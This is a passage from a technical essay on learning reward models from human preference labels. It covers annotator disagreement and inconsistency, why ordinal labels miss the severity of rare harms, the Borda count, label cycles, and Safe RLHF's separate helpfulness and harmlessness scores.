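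*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) looks for the same kind of trade-off in UltraFeedback, a popular open dataset rated by GPT-4 rather than people. The original ratings cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but developers often use a version that combines these ratings to label one answer preferred and another rejected. The study rescored 500 random pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose reward models matched the combined label on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but one trained to judge safety matched it on only 45.2%, slightly but significantly below chance.

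This suggests that the merged labels favour helpfulness, but it is weaker evidence that they favour it over safety. Harmlessness was not among the four attributes, and a scorer unrelated to the labels would match them about half the time. Two recipes usually differ little in safety, so a safety scorer may prefer either one for trivial reasons. If the labels consistently favoured helpfulness over safety, the safety scorer should disagree with them far more often on pairs where safety matters, but an average over 500 random pairs can't show whether it does.

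### What annotators disagree about

Most disagreement in general-purpose datasets has nothing to do with harm. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets built mainly from real users' requests. In MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer in 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. By that measure, annotators were divided on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

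The researchers then sorted small samples of the divided pairs by cause, often giving a pair more than one:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Level of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
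| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

The medicine pair is closest to the cases in which one answer complies and the other refuses, which made up about one in 20 divided pairs, or very roughly 2% of all pairs in MultiPref. Annotators disagreed more often about how a chatbot should refuse. One prompt asked why Latinos are privileged, and both answers rejected the premise, one by discussing privilege in general and the other by correcting the user. Such disagreements can matter a lot for safety, but a developer who measures agreement across a whole dataset will mostly measure tastes in length and layout.

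Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not error. The causes they found make this plausible, since people do differ in how much detail they like. But each annotator judged each pair only once, and an annotator might also choose between a long answer and a short one more or less at random. Even occasional mistakes can cause frequent disagreement when several people label a pair. If four annotators all held the same view but each strayed from it 12% of the time, they would split on about 40% of pairs, ignoring ties.

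Strong preferences on both sides are better evidence of settled differences between annotators. On 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one annotator who clearly preferred it. Small errors in judging two nearly equal answers shouldn't often lead to strong preferences in opposite directions. Careless clicks could, but they are a less natural explanation.

### When the same person answers twice

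Checking whether individuals are consistent requires them to judge the same thing more than once, which is rare in the most widely used datasets. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found two datasets with suitable repeats. In PRISM, people rate a chatbot's answers from 0 to 100, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is on the same scale.

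The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where one person's ratings of the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54.

Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to *non-attitudes*, a term from opinion research for answers that people give when they have no opinion. They classed another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, the neutral answer about Kanye West might seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. Four cases looked like misreadings, and only one seemed to involve a real view that was still forming.

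Constructed preferences are a form of difficulty within one person, while misreadings are noise. Non-attitudes are harder to place, since someone with no opinion about a greeting may just be clicking to get through the task. The researchers say that non-attitudes differ from constructed preferences in whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about. A greeting will therefore usually count as a non-attitude and a contested question as a constructed preference, whatever the person was thinking. The percentages describe only the 44 inconsistent cases, not all repeated ratings.

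PluriHarms compared harm ratings of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. In 71% of 281 comparisons, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100, and a reworded version 0. Such differences would be expected if people base some judgements on the wording in front of them, but they would also occur if a person misunderstood a technical sentence.

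Ghafouri and colleagues also split the annotators at the median level of inconsistency and found that the less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that the inconsistency is therefore not ordinary noise, which should cancel out.

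But ordinary noise could produce this pattern on a scale with fixed ends. Someone who clicks at random will average about 50, which looks lenient if most of the prompts are harmful, while someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has no room to be inconsistent by 15 points. It is therefore unclear whether the excluded people have more permissive values. The 18.6% matters just as much to a developer either way, because the verdicts will differ depending on whom they exclude.

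These data are all ratings of single items, so they aren't preference labels. A person whose standards drift may give an answer 87 one week and 54 the next, yet prefer it to the same alternative both times. The results are a good reason to repeat some comparisons in preference datasets, but they don't show how often annotators would reverse a choice between two answers.

Repeated labeling also can't show whether annotators understand the question the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give stable labels, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values when it actually came from different interpretations of the question. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to interview the annotators or compare their patterns of answers across many items.

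### Signs of hesitation and stable styles

How annotators read can give some indication of whether they found a choice hard. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The three people who judged each pair agreed less when they read for longer or moved back and forth more between the prompt and the answers.

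Slow reading followed by disagreement suggests that people found the choice difficult, because two people with settled but opposite views should be able to decide quickly, and careless people certainly can. It could also mean that they were being cautious about complicated answers. However, rereading an answer was associated with higher agreement, and people most often reread the answer they went on to choose, perhaps to confirm a decision they had already made. The researchers used only helpfulness comparisons, so nobody has yet shown that people hesitate more when one answer is more helpful and the other is safer.

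There is also evidence that people are more consistent than Ghafouri and colleagues' examples suggest, at least in how they judge. In 2026 Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, published *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on a large study in Britain and the United States. Participants talked to two anonymous chatbots about whatever they liked, then compared them on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and chose an overall winner. The company analysed nearly 49,000 votes with a clear winner:

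| Pattern of judgement | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| The winner was better on everything, with at most one tie | about 42% |
| The winner was better on some attributes and tied on the rest | about 41% |
| The loser was better on at least one attribute | about 17% |

Only the last group faced an open trade-off. In health, law, relationships and religion, trust was often the attribute that conflicted with their overall choice. These participants also rated themselves slightly less likely to use the winner again, at 4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.52 among those whose winner was better on everything.

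A participant who showed a more detailed version of one of these patterns was on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again with different chatbots and topics. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences between people. Such stable styles would be surprising if most votes were careless or improvised, but would be expected if people differ in how readily they let one attribute outweigh another.

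However, a consistent style of answering doesn't show that an annotator's verdicts are consistent, because someone who hurries through the form and ticks the same chatbot for everything will also show a stable pattern. Prolific found that a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation across the five questions, and thinks that most people form one general impression and let it influence their answers about each attribute. This is a problem for separate labels too, because an annotator who already prefers the cautious answer about painkillers may also mark it as more helpful, and the data then won't show the conflict between the attributes.

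Prolific also tried to use the content of the conversations to predict which chatbot each person would choose. Its accuracy never got much above 66%, even when it took account of the person's earlier judgements. The other third of the predictions may have been wrong because the method failed to detect some tastes, or because people would choose differently on another day. Prolific plans to find out by having the same people judge the same comparisons twice, but had not done so when it published the report.

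## What a single-score reward model learns from these labels

Even if every annotator judged every pair perfectly, a reward model trained on their labels could give the higher score to the worse of two answers. Each label records which answer was better but not by how much, and which answer is better on average sometimes depends on the size of the difference.

### A rare harm that doesn't affect the score

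*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) begins with an AI system that must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. The better choice depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. A simple calculation shows why preference labels may not contain that information.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a certain kind of question in style A or style B. In 99 of 100 uses, A turns out 1 unit better than B. In the other one, A causes harm and turns out H units worse than B. Annotators see the results before they judge and never make a mistake. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, which don't indicate whether A will cause harm.

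1. Annotators label A better in 99 uses and B better in one. That one label is the same whether H is 2 or 2 million.
2. The 100 uses look alike to the reward model, so it has to fit a single score gap to all of them.
3. The gap that best fits a 99/1 split is ln 99, or about 4.6.
4. The average advantage of A is (99 − H)/100 units per use, so A is worse on average once H exceeds 99.

| Harm H in the bad use | Share of labels for A | Fitted gap in favour of A | Average advantage of A per use |
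|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 99 | 99% | 4.6 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 4.6 | −9.01 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 4.6 | −999.01 |

If the starting model uses both styles equally often and β is 1, the exact solution to the training objective uses A 99 times as often as B in every row. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because they would split the same way. If A went wrong in one use out of 10, the reward gap would fall to 2.2. The labels therefore reflect the probability of the harm but not its severity.

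The threshold of 99 assumes that benefits and harms can be added up on a single scale. Someone who rejects that assumption would reject the threshold, but the gap would still be 4.6 however bad the harm was.

The result also depends on the reward model being unable to distinguish the uses that will go wrong from those that won't. A parent in an emergency and a person planning an overdose may type the same question about painkillers. If their prompts differed visibly, the reward model could learn to score A lower for the dangerous ones, even if the labels recorded only which option was preferred.

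### Trading one prompt against another

Even when the reward model can tell the prompts apart, a developer may have to choose between a chatbot that does better on one prompt and one that does better on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method using only ordinal labels can always find the chatbot the developer likes best, however many labels it has. The theorem concerns one developer's preferences, so it doesn't depend on disagreement between people. It assumes that the developer can rank all possible chatbots, and that a chatbot's value is the sum of the values of its answers to each prompt.

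The proof needs only two prompts:

1. Suppose the developer can choose between two models that differ only on these prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt and Model 2 to the second.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. One prefers Model 1 overall and the other prefers Model 2.
3. Both developers would give every pair of answers the same label, so their datasets would be identical.
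4. A method that receives identical data must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less.

For example, Model 1 might correct a dangerous error about drug interactions, while Model 2 improves the wording of a wedding toast. A developer of a medical chatbot might value the first improvement at 100 and the second at 1, and the owner of a speechwriting service might do the reverse. Each person's dataset would contain one win for each model.

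The theorem shows that ordinal labels can mislead, but not how often they do. It also doesn't apply if some available model gives the better answer to both prompts. To check whether training involves such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot from preference labels without a separate reward model. The loss was higher after training than before on 27 of 100 comparisons kept out of the training data. Some of these cases may be trade-offs between prompts, but the loss would also rise on any comparison with a mistaken or unusual label as the chatbot learned what most annotators prefer.

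### Whether disagreement reveals strength

Whitfill and Slocum argue that people can agree just as strongly about trivial differences as about important ones. This is their objection to defending preference labels on the grounds that the amount of disagreement among annotators shows how large a difference is. In one of their examples, two answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In another, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everybody would choose the better answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets have only one label for each pair, so disagreement can't be observed. They also found that scores learned from ordinal labels poorly matched what people said they would pay for an improvement.

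Comparisons with other answers can correct some of this. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer the clean answer to the misspelt one, which implies a score gap of 4.6 points. When annotators compare each of these with a vague answer, 90% prefer the clean answer and 88% prefer the misspelt one, which implies a gap of only 0.2 points between the clean and misspelt answers. No set of scores can fit all three results, so training produces a compromise that depends on how many comparisons of each kind the dataset contains.

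Kaufmann and colleagues point out that standard training learns how strong preferences are only through this kind of generalisation between comparisons. In simulations with known true values, they added simulated response times as a clue to strength, since people often answer faster when their preference is stronger. A reward model trained with these times needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match standard training. This suggests that ordinary labels carry some information about strength, but that a model needs more data to learn it.

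Disagreement among annotators does little to help a reward model learn the size of a rare harm. Suppose the annotators in the first example choose with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the true values. In each of the 99 good uses, 73% of them choose A. If H is 1, A gets 72.6% of all the labels and the fitted gap is 0.98. If H is 99 or more, A gets 72.4% and the gap is 0.96. The difference is small because one use in 100 can change A's overall share by at most one percentage point, however bad its result.

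Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove a more general limit in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. One person's repeated choices can reveal how much that person values each answer, but this method fails when labels come from many people with different values. If each person's chance of choosing an answer rose linearly with its value to them, the combined votes would reflect the average value. But the logistic curve used to model choices flattens out, so people with very strong preferences have little more influence on the total than people with fairly strong ones.

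Gölz and colleagues score each answer's value to a person from 0 to 1. They measure how much value a method loses by dividing the best achievable average value by the average the method achieves. As in the Boltzmann model, a number k measures how reliably people choose what they value more. When k is 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. At that k, if each person supplies one label, every method has some population for which the best achievable average is about 2.5 times what the method achieves. RLHF has a worse guarantee, especially when developers add the penalty for moving away from the starting model. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much value RLHF loses with a typical group of users.

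### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which question they were answering. In the rare-harm example, the hidden context is whether a given use is the one that goes wrong.

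They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against all the answers in the set, counting its comparison with itself as half a win. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

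In one example, answer X has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Answer Y has a value of 3 for 90% of people, including everyone who likes X, and 1 for the remaining 10%. Answer Z has a value of 2 for everyone.

| Answer | Average value | Share preferring it to X | Share preferring it to Y | Share preferring it to Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
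| Y | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

X has more than twice the average value of Y, and a majority prefers it to each of the other answers. Everyone in the example reports their preferences correctly. But the reward model still gives Y the highest score, because Y beats Z so consistently.

The same thing can happen when an answer matters greatly to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college and learns from its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which spares most students a minor annoyance but leaves the poorest without information they need to afford college.

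Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. They also note that Borda count's lower weight on extreme preferences can be an advantage, because it could be dangerous to let a few people with extreme views determine what a chatbot does.

No other way of training on the same labels could guarantee a ranking by average value. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everybody, and a second is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. If those values were 1 and −3 instead, its average would be −1. In both cases half of the labels favour each answer, so the labels can't show which answer has the higher average.

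Comparisons with other answers can also help the Borda count reflect rare harms. If the example included more styles whose results were always worse than B's but better than A's harmful result, A would beat each of them in 99 uses out of 100, and B would beat them every time. B's Borda count would overtake A's once there were more than 98 such styles.

That threshold doesn't depend on H. If H is 1,000, A would still wrongly rank first in a dataset with 50 intermediate styles. If H is 10, B would wrongly rank first in a dataset with 200 of them. The ranking would match average value if the added styles' results were evenly spaced from the worst result to the best, but developers don't choose answers that way and usually collect only a few for each prompt.

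### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on Anthropic's dataset, in which workers chose the more helpful answer in one task and the more harmful answer in the other. The prompts in the two tasks were so different that they revealed the task, and a reward model could learn to judge each kind separately. To hide the task, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons using the other task's question.

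They then trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both, and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to make a chatbot break its safety rules. Each pair had one safe answer and one that complied with the harmful request.

The researchers also trained reward models with their own method, *distributional preference learning*, which gives each answer a range of possible scores with a probability for each. Training maximizes the probability that a score drawn at random for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer. If some labels strongly favour a type of answer and others reject it, its scores spread widely. A developer can then rank answers by their average score or, to be more cautious, by a score near the bottom of the range. For the cautious ranking, the researchers used the score that an answer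 has a 1% chance of falling below.

| Training labels | How the reward model ranks answers | Share of jailbreak pairs where it preferred the unsafe answer | Share of ordinary pairs where it preferred the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average of ten possible scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
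| Both | Bottom 1% of ten possible scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking answers by the bottom of their score range, instead of by a single score, reduced the number of unsafe choices from 47 of the 187 pairs to 25, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 percentage points. A version that described each answer's scores by a bell curve reduced unsafe choices less, to 38 pairs (20.3%). A developer can also use the spread of scores as a sign that a dataset mixes different questions. In the bell-curve version, the answers' text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two sets.

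These results show that the method can detect and reduce the conflict between two sets of labels. However, the relabelling made that conflict harder to resolve than it was in the original dataset. The researchers also tested only the reward models' rankings and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

The method also can't recover the severity of a rare harm. Suppose the bell-curve version attributes all the variation in the rare-harm example to A. For A to win 99% of the time, its average score must be 2.33 standard deviations above B's score. The cutoff for the bottom 1% of A's range is 2.33 standard deviations below A's average, which is B's score, so the cautious ranking is a tie whatever H is. A would rank below B if it went wrong in one use out of 50, even if the harm was trivial, and above B if it went wrong in one use out of 1,000, even if the harm was fatal. The cautious ranking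 avoids answers that labels often disagree about, which may include controversial but harmless answers.

### Near-certain preferences

Almost unanimous labels cause a different problem, because when a preference is close to certain, a tiny change in its predicted probability can greatly change the prediction for another pair (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024, *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*).

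Suppose answer C is nonsense, so that 99% of annotators prefer A to it and 98% prefer B. Nobody has compared A with B. A developer trains two reward models on these labels, and because of random differences in training they fit the labels slightly differently:

| | Predicted share preferring A to C | Predicted share preferring B to C | Predicted share preferring A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 99.99% | 98% | 99.5% |
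| Second reward model | 98.01% | 98% | 50% |

Both models are within about one percentage point of the true share for each pair that annotators judged, but the first predicts a 99.5% chance that A is preferred to B, while the second predicts 50%. (Xu and Kankanhalli report about 96% for the first model, but their formula gives 99.5%.) The predictions differ this much because the logistic curve is nearly flat at the top. A share of 98.01% corresponds to a score gap of 3.9, and a share of 99.99% to a gap of 9.2. Even 100 labels may not distinguish these two shares, since an answer that wins 98% of the time has about a 13% chance of winning all 100 comparisons.

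The annotators in this example made no mistakes, and the problem gets worse the more they agree. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either represent near-certain preferences accurately and accept less stable predictions, or deliberately weaken those preferences. They also calculate that training on rankings of three or more answers would make predictions more stable, though these rankings cost more to collect.

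The researchers looked for the same instability in a language model by training Llama 3 8B with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of examples. They varied how often the second beat the third and included no comparisons of the first with the third. Fairly small changes in the data sometimes moved the trained model from almost never choosing an animal to almost always choosing it. However, some of these jumps occurred where the theory didn't predict them, so other features of the model or its training probably contributed.

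### Labels that form a cycle

Majority verdicts can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent, as in the earlier example of answers X, Y and Z. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) uses the same pattern, in which two of three annotators prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

A two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or 0.69. To match the labels, the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. But for any three scores, the differences around a cycle must add up to zero. If the dataset contains equal numbers of labels for each pair, training therefore gives all three answers the same score, and the reward model predicts a 50% split for every pair. It would make the same predictions if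 every annotator found the answers equally good.

The result may be worse if one of the pairs is missing. Suppose the developer collects labels only for X against Y and Y against Z. The reward model can fit every label share perfectly by scoring X 0.69 points above Y and Y 0.69 points above Z. It then predicts that 80% of annotators will prefer X to Z, but 67% prefer Z to X, and nothing in the dataset would reveal the mistake.

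Dong and colleagues study how this problem depends on the information available to the reward model. A reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, then calculates a score from it, so two answers with the same embedding must get the same score. The researchers divide the error that looks avoidable, meaning the model's loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the label shares, into two parts. *Embedding loss* comes from failing to distinguish answers that people judge differently, and *agreement cost* comes from preferences that no single score can represent.

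If the embedding can't distinguish X from Z in the cycle above, the reward model treats them as a single kind of answer, and Y wins half of its comparisons against it. The cycle disappears, and all the error is embedding loss. With a richer embedding that separates all three answers, the embedding loss is zero and all the error is agreement cost. The total error is about 0.06 per comparison in both cases.

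Dong and colleagues found this shift in invented data and in real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues. As embeddings became richer, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size, which they take as evidence that a richer embedding can make a reward model worse. But if a richer embedding keeps all the information in a simpler one, a reward model using it can reproduce the simpler model's scores, so the lowest achievable error on the same comparisons can't increase. The increases they observed presumably came from how they fitted the models. Their analysis does establish that better embeddings can't remove the error caused by cycles.

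Some newer methods avoid this error by learning a separate preference for each pair instead of one score for each answer. *Nash learning from human feedback* finds a mixture of answers that people prefer, on average, to any other mixture. For the cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. Koriyama and Liang propose a method that starts with one answer and repeatedly moves towards answers that people prefer to the current one. Both methods can represent cycles, but neither can recover the strength of a preference from ordinal labels. In the rare-harm example, A wins 99% of its comparisons with B, so Nash learning would also favour A whatever H was.

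### How imperfect annotators change the result

None of these failures requires annotators to be coarse or risk-insensitive. Those faults cause further errors, which depend on whether annotators judge the results of an answer or its prospects. In the rare-harm example, suppose that annotators who judge prospects know both H and the one-in-100 chance of harm, and that H is large enough for everybody to notice:

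| How annotators judge | Share choosing A | Style with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Results, without error | 99% | A, whatever H is |
| Results, without noticing 1-unit differences | 49.5% | B, whatever H is |
| Prospects, weighing the harm by its probability | 100% if H is below 99, 0% if it is above | The style that is better on average |
| Prospects, ignoring a one-in-100 chance | 100% | A, whatever H is |
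| Prospects, considering only the worst outcome | 0% | B, whatever H is |

The annotators in the second row, who have coarse judgement, choose at random in the 99 good uses and choose B in the bad one. This puts B ahead by only 0.02. That order happens to be right if H is 1,000 but is wrong if H is 10, so coarse judgement replaces one error with another.

Insensitivity to risk does more damage when annotators judge prospects. If the annotators weighed the harm correctly, the reward model would rank A and B correctly, so any mistake in the last two rows comes from them.

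Even the annotators who weigh the harm correctly don't show how much worse A is. They all choose B whether H is 100 or 1 million, although A is only 0.01 units worse per use in the first case and almost 10,000 units worse in the second. If the developer has to choose between a chatbot that gets this prompt right and one that does better on another prompt, they can't tell from the labels which prompt matters more.

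## One overall judgement or a separate label for each attribute

When annotators label helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the developer has to weigh one against the other. Dai and colleagues collected their separate labels for Safe RLHF, a method in which the developer does this by setting a limit on harm.

### How Safe RLHF works

Dai and colleagues trained two models. The reward model, R, learns from the helpfulness labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model, C, learns from the harmlessness labels and gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Comparisons alone would leave the cost model without a zero point, so the researchers also used the annotators' marks of "safe" or "unsafe". If answer w is more harmful than answer l, the loss is

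−ln σ(C(w) − C(l)) − ln σ(s(w) × C(w)) − ln σ(s(l) × C(l))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms treat each mark as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. A cost of 2 then corresponds to an 88% chance of an "unsafe" mark, and a cost of −2 to a 12% chance.

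Ideally, no answer would cost more than 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every answer, so the researchers limited the average:

maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ L

They set the limit L at 0 in the first of three rounds of training and at −3 in the other two. To enforce it, they trained the chatbot on a combined score, R − λC, along with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The multiplier λ is the price of harm in units of helpfulness, and it changes during training:

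ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average C − L)

Suppose that λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the limit is −3, as at the start of the third round. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, so ln λ rises from 0 to 0.08 and λ rises to 1.08. If it stayed at −1, λ would be almost 4 after ten updates. If the average cost were −5, λ would fall to 0.92 in one update, and training would put more weight on helpfulness.

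Even a small change in λ can reverse the order of two answers. In the medicine pair, suppose answer A, which gives the dangerous dose, has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and answer B, which sends the reader to a pharmacist, has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1.

| λ | Combined score of A | Combined score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1.08 | 1.92 | 2.08 | B |
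| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |

### Results against a single label and fixed weights

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. Human annotators marked 53% of the original model's answers to the test prompts as harmful, but 2.5% of the final model's. The final model's Elo rating from human judges was 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, judges should therefore prefer the final model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

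To test the effect of the labels, the researchers had annotators give single overall labels to the answers from the first round, then trained a chatbot on those labels in the conventional way. The chatbot became notably more helpful, but in GPT-4 evaluations its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

That comparison changed more than the type of label, because Safe RLHF also used "safe" and "unsafe" labels and a limit that the researchers chose. The annotators who gave single labels may have cared more about helpfulness than the researchers did. If so, the chatbot trained on those labels learned the annotators' priorities, and the result reflects the difference between their priorities and the researchers'.

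Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, in place of the moving multiplier. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one attribute but made the other worse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but Safe RLHF still did better. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should produce the same chatbot. The moving multiplier may therefore have helped mainly by finding a good weight without a search, or by making training more stable.

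Later comparisons are less favourable to Safe RLHF. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with *reward soup*, which trains one chatbot for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages their parameters. Reward soup scored higher on both attributes for two of the three language models tested, and Safe RLHF scored higher on both for the third. The scores came from the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. Reward soup also needs separate labels, so these results are evidence against Safe RLHF's limit as a way of combining attributes, not against labelling them separately.

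### The case for one overall judgement

One objection to separate scores builds on Chang's distinction between values that share a scale and options that people can rank. It has two premises:

1. Helpfulness and harmfulness are incommensurable. If an answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a harmfulness of 2, neither number means anything in terms of the other.
2. Answers are still comparable with respect to a covering consideration, such as benefit to humanity. If someone asks how to build a bomb, refusing is better than explaining, and we can know this without measuring either value.

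On this view, a developer who combines separate scores relies on a scale that doesn't exist. The developer should instead ask annotators which answer would benefit humanity more, and train one reward model on their verdicts. Its proponents accept that combined scores do well on current tests, but predict that these scores will lead to bad choices in new situations with trade-offs the developer didn't foresee.

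The first premise is right about the scores themselves. Each score is measured in units of the annotators' noise on that question, so a unit of reward isn't comparable to a unit of cost. With λ at 0.8, A leads B in the medicine pair by 2.2 to 1.8. If more careful annotators judged harm so consistently that both costs doubled, B would lead by 2.6 to 1.4, even though neither answer's harmfulness had changed.

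However, this doesn't show that using a weight is a mistake. A developer can choose an exchange rate without believing that it existed beforehand, just as a court can set damages for a broken leg. If the premise is true, the weight is a decision that somebody has to justify, and they should check it again whenever the reward or cost model changes.

The second premise is less secure. The bomb example is easy because the harm is enormous and the benefit is small, so it doesn't show that people can rank answers whose advantages are more evenly matched. Annotators also agreed less often on overall labels than on separate ones in Dai and colleagues' data. Asking annotators to judge "benefit to humanity" might help by giving them all the same question, but it could also lead them to guess at distant consequences.

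Even if both premises are true, using a single label still leaves the developer with a common scale, although the annotators don't need one. The Bradley–Terry model converts their overall judgements into numbers, and the gaps between those numbers affect how far training moves the chatbot.

A developer can avoid setting an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness by giving harmlessness priority. Liang and colleagues tested a rule that used the helpfulness label when both answers were safe and the harmlessness label otherwise. For all three language models, the resulting chatbots scored lower on harmlessness than those trained with Safe RLHF, and they scored higher on helpfulness for only one. But Liang and colleagues trained their chatbots directly on the labels, without reward or cost models, so the rule may not have caused the weaker results.

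*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the prediction about new situations. The researchers used a single-score model trained on preference labels and an attribute model trained on ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and tested them on prompts from a different source than their training data. They then trained chatbots on the average of the two models' scores. Based on scores from a larger reward model, the chatbots improved steadily and did better than with two earlier methods meant to stop chatbots from exploiting errors in the reward. But using the average to pick the best of many answers worked less well than using the single score alone, apparently because the attribute model was weak.

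The best results came from training one network on both overall judgements and separate attribute ratings. Its single overall score worked about as well as an average that included its attribute scores. This suggests that separate ratings can improve an overall score even if the developer never combines them by formula. However, the experiment didn't examine conflicts between helpfulness and harm, and the final judge was a reward model that gave a single score.

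### Who makes the trade-off

The main disagreement is over who should weigh the attributes. With a single overall label, annotators weigh them case by case. They can consider that someone asking about dangerous doses has mentioned a toddler, or that a joke would be cruel to one person and harmless to another. But annotators may weigh the attributes differently, and a contractor's quick judgement can decide a question of policy.

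When attributes are labelled separately, the developer sets the trade-off between them with a weight or a limit. The developer can change that choice without collecting new labels, and outsiders can inspect and criticise it if the developer publishes it. The same weight or limit applies to every prompt, though. The reward and cost models can account for the details of a case when they score each attribute, but they can't make a unit of harm matter more in one conversation than in another.

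A stated weight may also have a different effect from the one the developer expects. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava. When the researchers subtracted the lava penalty directly from the reward, even a weight of 0.01 cut visits to the lava almost to the minimum. They got more gradual control by first calculating how much better or worse than average each action was on each measure, and then applying the weights.

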